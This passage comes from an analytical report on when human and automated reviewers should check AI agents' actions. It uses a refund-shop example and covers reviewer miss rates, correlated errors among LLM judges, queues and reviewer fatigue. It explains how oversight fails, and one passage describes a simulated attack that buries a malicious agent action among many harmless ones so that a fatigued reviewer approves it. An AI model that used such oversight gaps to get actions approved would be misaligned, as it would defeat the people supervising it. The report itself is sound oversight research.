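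These testers were writing code when the approval prompts interrupted them, whereas a refund clerk's job is to check refunds. The 13.6% figure is therefore a reason for caution about prompts that interrupt other work, but a poor estimate for a dedicated reviewer.

### Confident reviewers who miss errors

People still miss many errors even when they are paying attention to the agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining why. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

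The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They handed in work that still contained the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organization therefore can't identify its weak reviewers by asking how confident they are.

In 65 of the 71 failures, the participant did something beyond the compulsory check. In 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or telling the agent to "check" its work. In 40 cases the participant tested something that the task made risky, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five cases the participant looked at that evidence but didn't see what it meant. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would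 not have exposed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

Four participants recognised a defect but failed to repair it. At an approval gate, recognising the problem is enough, so the comparable catch rate is nearer 45%. However, the conditions favoured the participants in one respect, because four of the six tasks contained some kind of defect. The study used a controlled agent with planted errors, and the results might differ in a large project with a current agent.

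Results varied widely by task. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. If the refund clerk caught two types of fraud at these rates, her threshold would be 0.67% for the first type, and her review would never be worthwhile for the second. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

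Better reviews may also take longer. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this by assuming that longer reviews miss fewer errors, but that some share of errors would escape a review of any length. In that model, the error probability at which a review becomes worth starting is inversely proportional to the share of errors a reviewer can find, much as the threshold c/(dL) is inversely proportional to d.

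*Automation bias* is the tendency to go along with an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues describe earlier research in which trust, workload and the system's reliability affected how much people did this. Automation bias may explain some of the misses, but their experiment can't separate its effect from the difficulty of reading code, because no group judged the same code without knowing that an agent wrote it.

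*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a takeaway order and believed it, although the basket held only two. In later studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying that the agent's process had been "reasonable". Of the three designs tested, the flowchart displayed this process most prominently, and participants using it found errors least often.

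The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the threshold formula, this interface lowers c and leaves d about the same. Each study had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The paper also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

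Mitchell and colleagues cite other studies to argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the output alone. In the refund shop, the clerk should therefore see the order record and the photograph as well as the agent's summary of them.

### Errors that reviewers seldom see

At the shop, 98% of refunds are correct, so most of those the clerk checks contain no error. In two decades of experiments with pictures, psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that established it, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals may do no better. *Individual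 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these are the worst figures from each field, and rarity may not be the only cause.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from a non-target, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target. Rarity had no significant effect on sensitivity, but people wanted more evidence when targets were rare. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

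When the criterion shifts in this way, d and f both fall, so the clerk rejects fewer correct refunds as well as fewer wrong ones. This would be sensible if both mistakes cost the same, but at the shop they don't. She should reject any refund that still looks more than 4.76% likely to be wrong after she has examined it, but because wrong refunds are rare, she tends to approve more of them instead.

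The evidence is less tidy than the average suggests:

- Early laboratory studies with radiologists disagreed about whether rarity changed their sensitivity or their criterion.
- Several experiments, including ones on road hazards and blood cells, found the effect only when participants learned after each image whether they had been right. Across all the studies, this kind of feedback enlarged the shift.
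- In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count more things as targets when targets became rare.
- Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can be a sign that null results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think that differences between the studies explain it better, and that unpublished results would be unlikely to overturn the finding. They could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible effects.

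Researchers also disagreed about whether some of the misses were slips of the finger. Someone who has pressed "nothing there" fifty times may press it again before finishing the search. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that people rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their answers. Van Wert and colleagues replied in 2009 that people still frequently missed some types of rare targets. Giving reviewers a few seconds to take back an approval would be an easy precaution, but it won't prevent every miss.

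A refund clerk rarely hears at once whether she was right, so rarity may lower her catch rate less than it does in laboratory studies with feedback. Even the full effect, a fall from 93% to 70%, would raise the threshold only from 0.54% to 0.71% if f is zero, and reviewing an ordinary refund would still be worth $3.60. Rarity on this scale can't by itself explain why Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

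The shop can't treat the clerk's catch rate as fixed, because it may change with how common wrong refunds are among those she reviews. If the agent improves from 20 wrong refunds in 1,000 to one, the clerk may catch a smaller share of them than before. If the shop raises its review threshold, she sees fewer safe refunds, so wrong ones make up more of what she reviews and she may catch a larger share of them.

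Attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including filming people as they search, making them wait before they answer, and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at. Their own experiments had more success with planted targets. In the first, 102 students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained the letter T. Adding 50 displays whose answers the researchers knew, with feedback after each, raised the share of real targets that the students found, and false alarms stayed rare. Scattering planted targets through the session worked about as well as presenting a block of mixed displays halfway through.

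Planting targets mainly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. A shop that plants forged receipts should expect its clerk to get better at spotting forged receipts, but not necessarily duplicate claims. Planting can also increase false rejections. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having two people read each scan.

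Planted refunds also take up the clerk's time. Planting one for every five real refunds, as in that first experiment, would add 30 cents of wages to each real review and bring c to $2.30. If planting raised the clerk's catch rate from 70% to 80%, the value of checking an ordinary refund would rise from $3.60 to $4.10. The review threshold would stay at about 0.7%, so planting would improve the reviews the shop already does without making it worthwhile to review more refunds.

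## How much does a second check add when both checkers make the same mistakes?

A shop whose clerk misses some fraud can have a supervisor check the refunds she approves. Suppose each of them catches 80% of wrong refunds and neither rejects a correct one. If there are 20 wrong refunds in a day, the clerk stops 16 and approves 4. If the supervisor catches 80% of those 4, an average of 0.8 gets through. But the supervisor's 80% rate is for wrong refunds in general, and these 4 are the ones the clerk missed. If she missed them because the forgeries were good, he will probably miss most of them too.

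What he adds therefore depends on his catch rate among the errors she missed. Write d₁ for her catch rate and d₂ for his. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a wrong refund is (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂), or 4%. If their misses have a correlation ρ, it is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + ρ√[d₁(1 − d₁)d₂(1 − d₂)].

Dividing this by 1 − d₁ gives the share of her misses that he also misses. If both checkers have the same catch rate d, he catches a share d(1 − ρ) of her misses.

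| Correlation | Both miss | His catch rate on her misses | His $2 check pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | never |

In the last column, p is the error probability before the clerk looks. Even if the two checkers' mistakes are uncorrelated, p has to be well above the 0.63% that justifies one such reviewer before a second is worth adding, because the clerk has already removed four-fifths of the errors. Of the 984 ordinary refunds she approves in a day, 4 are wrong. A supervisor who caught all 4 would save an average of $1.63 per approved refund, less than the $2 cost of each review.

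The two checkers' catch rates alone don't determine how much they will catch together. According to Tammet and colleagues, the probability that at least one of two events happens lies between the larger of their probabilities and the sum of the two, capped at 100%. Two checkers that each catch 80% of wrong refunds could therefore catch anywhere from 80% to 100% together, and a manager who claims 96% is assuming that their mistakes are independent.

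Overlapping mistakes do have one benefit, which is that the two checkers wrongly reject fewer refunds. If either person can stop a refund and each rejects 5% of correct ones, together they reject 9.75% when their mistakes are independent, but only 5% when they always reject the same ones.

### Commands that a person and a classifier both judged

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also ran its classifier on the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It published the total that each side stopped and the number that only one side stopped. The other counts follow by subtraction. The analysis below is simple arithmetic on these counts and was not done by Anthropic.

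| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of all commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Adding a tester to the classifier raises the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

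The correlation between the checkers' mistakes is only about 0.09, yet it removes more than half of what the testers would have added if the mistakes were uncorrelated. Correlation can't get close to 1 when one checker catches far more than the other. With these totals its maximum is 0.14, at which the testers would stop nothing the classifier had allowed. The correlation hardly reduces what the classifier adds to the testers' review, since the classifier blocked 800 of the 910 commands that testers approved, or 87.9%, compared with 89.0% overall.

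With a catch rate of 5.2% and no false rejections, the refund threshold c/(dL) is about 9.7%, compared with 3.7% at a catch rate of 13.6%. The threshold applies to p, the probability that a refund is still wrong after the classifier has allowed it. If a classifier stopped 89% of wrong refunds and no correct ones, a refund with a 2% initial chance of being wrong would have a p of 0.22%. The initial chance would have to be about 49% for p to reach the 9.7% threshold. Refusing beats paying once p exceeds 4.76%, so the shop should refuse long before p reaches the threshold, and this second check is never the best option.

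Six cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The exact 95% interval for 6 out of 116 runs from 1.9% to 10.9%, which puts the threshold anywhere from 26% down to 4.6%. At the favourable end, a human check is the best option only between 4.6% and 4.8%. The interval excludes 13.6%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the interval treats the 116 commands as separate cases, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the classifier's misses were mostly repeats of a few commands, the uncertainty is greater.

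### Where shared mistakes come from

The simplest cause is incomplete evidence, as with a forged receipt that looks genuine to everyone who sees the photograph.

Two checkers can also make the same mistake because both rely on the agent's own account of what it did. If both read a summary that leaves out last week's refund, both will probably approve a duplicate. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which an incorrect AI opinion swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced.

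An automated checker can make the same mistakes as the agent even if it never reads the agent's explanation. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 language models as solvers and checkers of problems with known answers. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or another model in their family had produced. Checking another family's answers improved accuracy most, and self-checking improved it least. These results are a good reason not to let the refund agent's own model approve its refunds. They are only indirect evidence about persuasion, because the researchers varied how similar the models were and not how convincing the answers sounded.

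### Language models that fail together

A second checker from a different company can still make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models came from the same company.

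An approval gate has only two verdicts, so what matters there is how often two models are wrong about the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and an error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. A standard formula converts k judges with an average correlation ρ into

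k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which gives 2.2 votes for the nine models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Many of the items were ones on which people disagree too, but difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset.

Newer and more accurate models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the d(1 − ρ) formula, a judge with 92% accuracy would be right on only about 40% of the cases that another such judge got wrong, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

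The evidence conflicts on how much it helps to use a second checker from a different company. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Together, its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, based on earlier research.

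Adding models and taking a majority vote can even lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

### Two readers and two signatures

Many European breast-screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screenings for about two years, long enough for many missed cancers to come to light. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who couldn't see the first verdict, found 82 more. Both readers missed another 168. Of these, 162 appeared between screenings, and staff found the other 6 because the person taking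 the images had flagged them.

The first readers caught 71% of the 866 cancers, but the second readers caught only 33% of the 250 that the first had missed. If the second readers are as good as the first overall, the correlation is about 0.54, similar to that of the three language models. Some of the 168 cancers that both readers missed were probably invisible on the image or hadn't yet developed, so the correlation reflects missing evidence as well as human error. The second readers also raised 530 more false alarms, or 6.5 for each extra cancer found, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first readers.

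Hiding the first verdict from the second checker is an easy remedy, but the Dutch figures show that both checkers still miss many of the same cases. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of hiding it, using the records of 1.1 million women in England. At a woman's first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall her, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the verdict and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw no problem, the second wanted a recall 2.3% of the time either way.

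So these readers tended to follow the first reader's verdict when it flagged a woman, but not when it cleared her. A supervisor who sees only refunds that the clerk has approved is in the second situation, where hiding the first reader's verdict made no difference. Hiding it had no clear effect on the number of cancers found, but the screening centres chose for themselves whether to hide it, so other differences between them could have masked an effect. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers with the verdict hidden and 76% with it visible. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, whereas the English centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

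In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but they didn't count cancers that appeared between screenings.

Hospital medication checks resemble dual approval of a payment because they often require two signatures. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on these checks, nurses may carry out more than 90% of the required double checks, yet only about 1% are fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influences the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

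*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards that were short of people and time, reports that some nurses thought a second check was superfluous for many medicines because they already knew the drugs and the patients. One nurse argued that a dose that was right on Wednesday was still right today. A second signature on a refund could easily become a similar formality, although these hospital studies can't show how often that happens with payments.

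### Different checkers and different evidence

Mammogram-reading software can help test whether a different kind of checker makes different mistakes. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. The system flagged 91.3% of the cancers that human screening had found, but only about 25% of those that human readers had missed and that came to light later. Even so, replacing the second human reader with the software in a simulation raised cancer detection by 18% to 20%, finding 231 cancers that human screening had missed and missing 40 that it had found. Google employees were among the researchers, and arbitration in practice may differ from the simulation.

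*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result from Germany. Of 115 cancers, the average radiologist missed 27. A second radiologist would have found about 17 of those, and the software about 23. But the 115 include only cancers that a radiologist or the software had found. Leaving out the cases that everyone missed makes every checker look better and makes their mistakes look less alike. A shop that checks refunds has the same problem if it counts only the fraud that its checkers report.

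Trials give the software modest support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a trial in which one radiologist and the software together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9%). In the larger MASAI trial, which randomised 105,915 Swedish women, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. MASAI also used the software to choose which women's scans needed two readers, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of a different second checker. Its later results, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed 12% fewer cancers between screenings with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

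A checker can also make different mistakes from the first model but be too inaccurate to be useful. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. By the general formula, one of these small models, with 66% accuracy, would be right on about 55% of the cases that a leading model got wrong, compared with 40% for a second leading model. But it would also reject about a third of what the first model got right, while the second leading model would reject 3.5%. If those rates carried over to refunds and both checks cost $2, the threshold would be 3.8% for the small model and 1.7% for the leading model.

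New evidence addresses the cause more directly. In the shop example, 10% of the possibly forged receipts are forged, and without further evidence the shop should refuse the whole group. Suppose that asking the issuer costs $5 per receipt and exposes 90% of forgeries without rejecting any valid receipt. The average result per receipt is then $18 of goodwill, minus $4 for missed forgeries and the $5 fee, which is $9 better than refusing. Another look at the photograph would only add to the cost. The nursing review likewise recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order, without cues from the first. But the hospital data include so few fully independent checks that it is hard to tell how much they would help.

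Before paying for a second checker, the shop can plant wrong refunds and count how many of the clerk's misses the supervisor catches. Correlation alone can be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues altered a dataset so that one group of judges failed together, the correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though their majority decisions became less reliable. The direct count takes more work, because a clerk who catches 80% of wrong refunds leaves only about 100 of every 500 planted to test the supervisor.

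## How should limited and tiring reviewers be used?

Second checks, planted refunds and ordinary reviews all take the same clerk's time, and the threshold formulas so far assume she has enough of it. Suppose she works 480 minutes a day and the agent proposes the refunds below. She never rejects a correct refund, and the shop pays any refund she doesn't review.

| Refund | Number | L | p | Expected loss | Catch rate | Minutes per review | Loss prevented per minute |
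|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged item, photograph only | 60 | $400 | 4% | $16 | 75% | 3 | $4.00 |
| Ordinary return | 200 | $400 | 1% | $4 | 90% | 3 | $1.20 |
| Very expensive item | 20 | $4,000 | 0.5% | $20 | 75% | 15 | $1.00 |
| Receipt that may be a forgery | 60 | $400 | 4.5% | $18 | 15% | 3 | $0.90 |

Reviewing all 340 refunds would take 21 hours, so she has to choose. The shop pays her the same whichever refunds she picks, so it should rank them by the expected loss that each minute of her time prevents, which is pdL divided by the length of the review. She then reviews all 60 photograph claims and has time for 100 ordinary returns, preventing $1,080 of losses in total. If she ranked the refunds by expected loss instead, she would spend the whole day on expensive items and doubtful receipts and prevent only $462.

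The *shadow price* of a limited resource is what one more unit of it would be worth. An extra minute would go to ordinary returns and prevent $1.20 of losses, so the clerk's time has a shadow price of $1.20 a minute, and one more three-minute review slot would be worth $3.60. If w is the shadow price and t is the length of a review in minutes, a refund deserves a review when pdL exceeds wt. The threshold is then

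p* = wt ÷ (dL).

For ordinary returns, this gives a threshold of 1%, compared with 0.56% when a review simply costs $2. The same w gives thresholds of 0.6% for the expensive items and 6% for the doubtful receipts, and neither type reaches its threshold. The shop can find w by starting low and raising it until the refunds above their thresholds can be reviewed within 480 minutes.

The shop can also use the shadow price to decide when to hire. Another hour of a clerk's time would prevent $72 of losses and cost $30 in wages. Even reviewing the doubtful receipts returns $54 an hour, so the shop should pay for all 21 hours if it can find the staff. When there are several clerks, each has her own limit and error rates. DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases to fraud analysts, is designed to handle this problem.

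### Ranking by risk and ranking by review value

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking AI-generated answers for review. Its benchmark has 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. One method ranked the answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other multiplied that risk by how easily a reviewer could repair the error and by the error's impact, then divided by the review cost, which was the same for every answer.

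A review budget of 20% covers 144 answers. Since 360 answers were wrong, at least 216 of them, a share of 0.600, had to go unreviewed. Ranking by value left 0.600 of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by risk left 0.605, so almost every review under either ranking went to a wrong answer. But the two rankings picked different wrong answers. The share still exposed after repair was 0.716 with the value ranking and 0.881 with the risk ranking, which means about 102 answers were repaired with the value ranking and 43 with the risk ranking.

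The researchers assumed how repairable each error was, largely from its type, rather than having anyone repair the answers. In their benchmark, a reviewer can always correct a wrong number from the source but can never correct an overstated scope. The value ranking used its own repairability scores for the same error types, which gave it a built-in advantage. When the researchers raised the two components of those scores by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The value ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many were hard to repair. Weighted by severity, the unreviewed share rose from 0.549 to 0.668.

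Most queues contain fewer errors than this benchmark. When the researchers cut the share of wrong answers to 5%, the gap in exposed share between the two methods narrowed but remained. Both methods left about 0.155 of the wrong answers unreviewed, and the exposed share after repair was 0.632 for the risk ranking and 0.551 for the value ranking.

At an approval gate, the clerk only has to reject a wrong refund, not repair it, but the benchmark gives no credit for rejection. The catch rate therefore replaces repairability in Park and colleagues' formula. A wrong refund that the clerk can spot but can't correct still belongs high in the queue.

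Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from *READY or Not* in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. This may be because the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance. At 1,000 refunds a day and three minutes per review, the difference would be nearly five hours of a clerk's time each day.

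### What one more request does to a queue

The clerk can rank refunds only if she has them all in front of her. But an agent's requests arrive one at a time, and each customer waits while the clerk reviews earlier requests. The shop can still use a shadow price calculated from previous days as its cutoff, but it also has to account for the losses caused by waiting.

Suppose a review takes two minutes on average and costs $1 in wages plus a $1 fee for a card check. Each minute that a request spends waiting or under review costs the shop another 10 cents. Requests arrive at random, and the length of a review varies randomly around its average. If λ requests arrive per hour and the clerk can handle μ = 30, a request spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours waiting and under review.

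| Requests an hour | Mean time in the system | Total delay added by one more request | Threshold counting only its own delay | Threshold counting all the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | 0.65% | 0.95% |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 200 minutes | 1% | 5.5% |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 1,800 minutes | 2% | 45.5% |

At 27 requests an hour, a new request spends an average of 20 minutes in the system, which costs $2. Adding the $2 for the review and dividing by $400 gives a threshold of 1%. But the new request also delays the requests behind it. On average, nine requests are already in the system when it arrives, so it brings the total to ten. The clerk clears only three more requests an hour than arrive, so the queue takes 200 minutes to empty. In that time about 90 more requests arrive, and each waits about two minutes longer because of the new one. Those 180 minutes, plus the request's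 own 20, cost $20. The full cost of the review is $22, and the threshold is 5.5%.

In general, the total delay is μ/(μ − λ)² hours. It grows much faster than the wait, so a manager who looks only at the average wait will send too many refunds to the clerk.

The conclusion changes because the shop can also refuse refunds. Reviewing the next ordinary refund would cost $22, which is above the limit of about $19, so the shop should pay or refuse it without a review. Under these assumptions, the shop should stop adding ordinary refunds to the queue once arrivals exceed about 26.7 an hour, even though the clerk could in principle handle 30.

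Hiring a second clerk would cut the mean time at 27 requests an hour from 20 minutes to 2.5. This would save $47 an hour in delay and cost $30 an hour in wages. More uniform reviews would also help. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean time with one clerk would be 11 minutes.

At 27 and 29 requests an hour, the queue takes more than a working day to reach the average waits in the table, so a team that starts each morning with no backlog would have shorter waits than the table lists.

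### A threshold that rises with the backlog

The clerk's software tracks the current length of the queue, so the shop doesn't have to rely on an average. If requests keep arriving at 27 an hour, each new one adds 20 minutes of total delay for every request in the system, including itself. The threshold is 1% when the clerk is free, 3% with four requests ahead and 5.5% with nine ahead. With eight or more ahead, the shop should pay or refuse an ordinary refund without asking her. These figures are somewhat too high if the shop applies the rule consistently, because a higher threshold means fewer requests join the queue later.

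Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, use a more general model to prove that the best threshold rises with the backlog. They criticise earlier work on when an AI system should defer to a person for treating the cost of asking as fixed. They argue that in a company with a fixed team, the real cost is the delay each case imposes on the ones behind it, which changes with the queue.

Their model also covers an AI system that temporarily becomes less reliable. The threshold should then fall, so that people review more cases and the risk rises less, though the queue gets longer. This is awkward for the shop, because the agent needs more reviews just when the queue is growing. Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold can meet a safety standard without the queue growing forever. Their model assumes that reviewers never tire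 and counts no losses from reviewers' mistakes, so a real team would reach that limit sooner.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses similar queueing formulas to argue that developers can't choose which actions to escalate without also deciding how many reviewers to employ. If the expected wait is longer than the time available to reverse the action, it recommends adding reviewers, escalating less or blocking the action. When nobody can review an action in time, the system must refuse it.

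With a one-hour limit, about 5% of the shop's requests would miss the deadline at 27 requests an hour, and about 37% at 29. The shop would refuse all the late requests, although most would be valid. A manager who sees only the number of frauds might not notice this, which is a good reason to track the age of the queue and the time reviewers spend on each request, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises.

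### Simulated reviewers who tire

Queues delay reviews, and reviewers may also review less well as a long day goes on. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk, and every action that scored above a cutoff went to a simulated reviewer.

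The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, each review lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
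| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds. This result follows directly from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data about people. If the simulated reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be safest. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a human study. The percentages of danger let through also depend on a weak risk scorer and a set of actions chosen to be difficult, so they are poor evidence about ordinary work.

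The simulation does show how to estimate the cost of tiredness, if reviewers tire. Suppose the refund clerk followed Turan's curve and had passed her capacity, with 30 ordinary refunds still to review that day, each with an expected loss of $8. One more review would lower her catch rate on those 30 by 2 percentage points, adding $4.80 to the review's $2 cost. An unnecessary review early in a shift can therefore cost more in later mistakes than in wages, though the last review of the day adds no such cost.

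An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Turan simulated one malicious action hidden behind many harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. The attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions when the system escalated 26%. A fraudster could try this on the refund shop by filing dozens of routine claims before the false one.

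Turan credits Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) with the idea of a system that adapts to a tiring reviewer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* describes their method, FALCON, which decides for each case whether a classifier or a person should answer, and counts how many cases the person has already handled. In their model, a person's accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. During training, a penalty for asking the person increases whenever the system exceeds its review budget. The penalty works as a shadow price that the system learns by trial and error.

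The researchers compared FALCON with four methods that assume people never tire. On one set of photographs, they trained all the methods for each fatigue pattern and averaged accuracy over different review budgets. FALCON beat the best of them by 0.8 percentage points when the simulated person hardly tired and by 5 points when the person tired quickly. So a system that tracks tiredness isn't much use unless the reviewers tire.

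Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers. At the start, these readers recalled 78% of the cases they should have, and after 100 readings they recalled 66%. FALCON still did best. Only the curve came from people, though, as the answers were simulated and the images were of colon tissue.

### Measured changes in real reviewers

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) provides the closest thing to fatigue data fitted to individual people. In its data on 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 small photographs, only 18 workers (0.7%) lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session.

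The researchers picked three of those 18 and trained a system to track how each one's accuracy changed over time. When they replayed the three workers' real answers, the system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than one that ignored time, although the last difference could easily be chance. These gains are for people chosen because their accuracy changed a lot, and would have been much smaller for most of the other workers.

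A second experiment used the pattern of radiologists' work over a week. When Mou and colleagues scaled it to the accuracy range of real radiologists, the changes were too small to affect which cases should go to a person, so they had to exaggerate the pattern to compare their methods. They also point out that a system cannot learn whether a tired person has recovered if it stops sending them cases.

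Evidence from breast screening suggests that reviewers' performance doesn't always decline as they work through more cases. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found didn't measurably change over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also recalled fewer women for further tests, 3.24% by the 200th case compared with 4.66% at the start, and spent less time on each case.

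If a refund clerk changed in the same way, her threshold would fall during a session. With a catch rate of 80%, a drop in her false rejection rate from 5% to 3.5% would lower the threshold from 0.93% to 0.84%.

Most other field studies also found a small effect. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian screening study in which radiologists found about 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms by the 100th case than at the start. In an airport study, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour with an optional break detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. The English data came from a trial that changed the order of cases to reduce the effect of tiredness, but the change made no difference in short work sessions.

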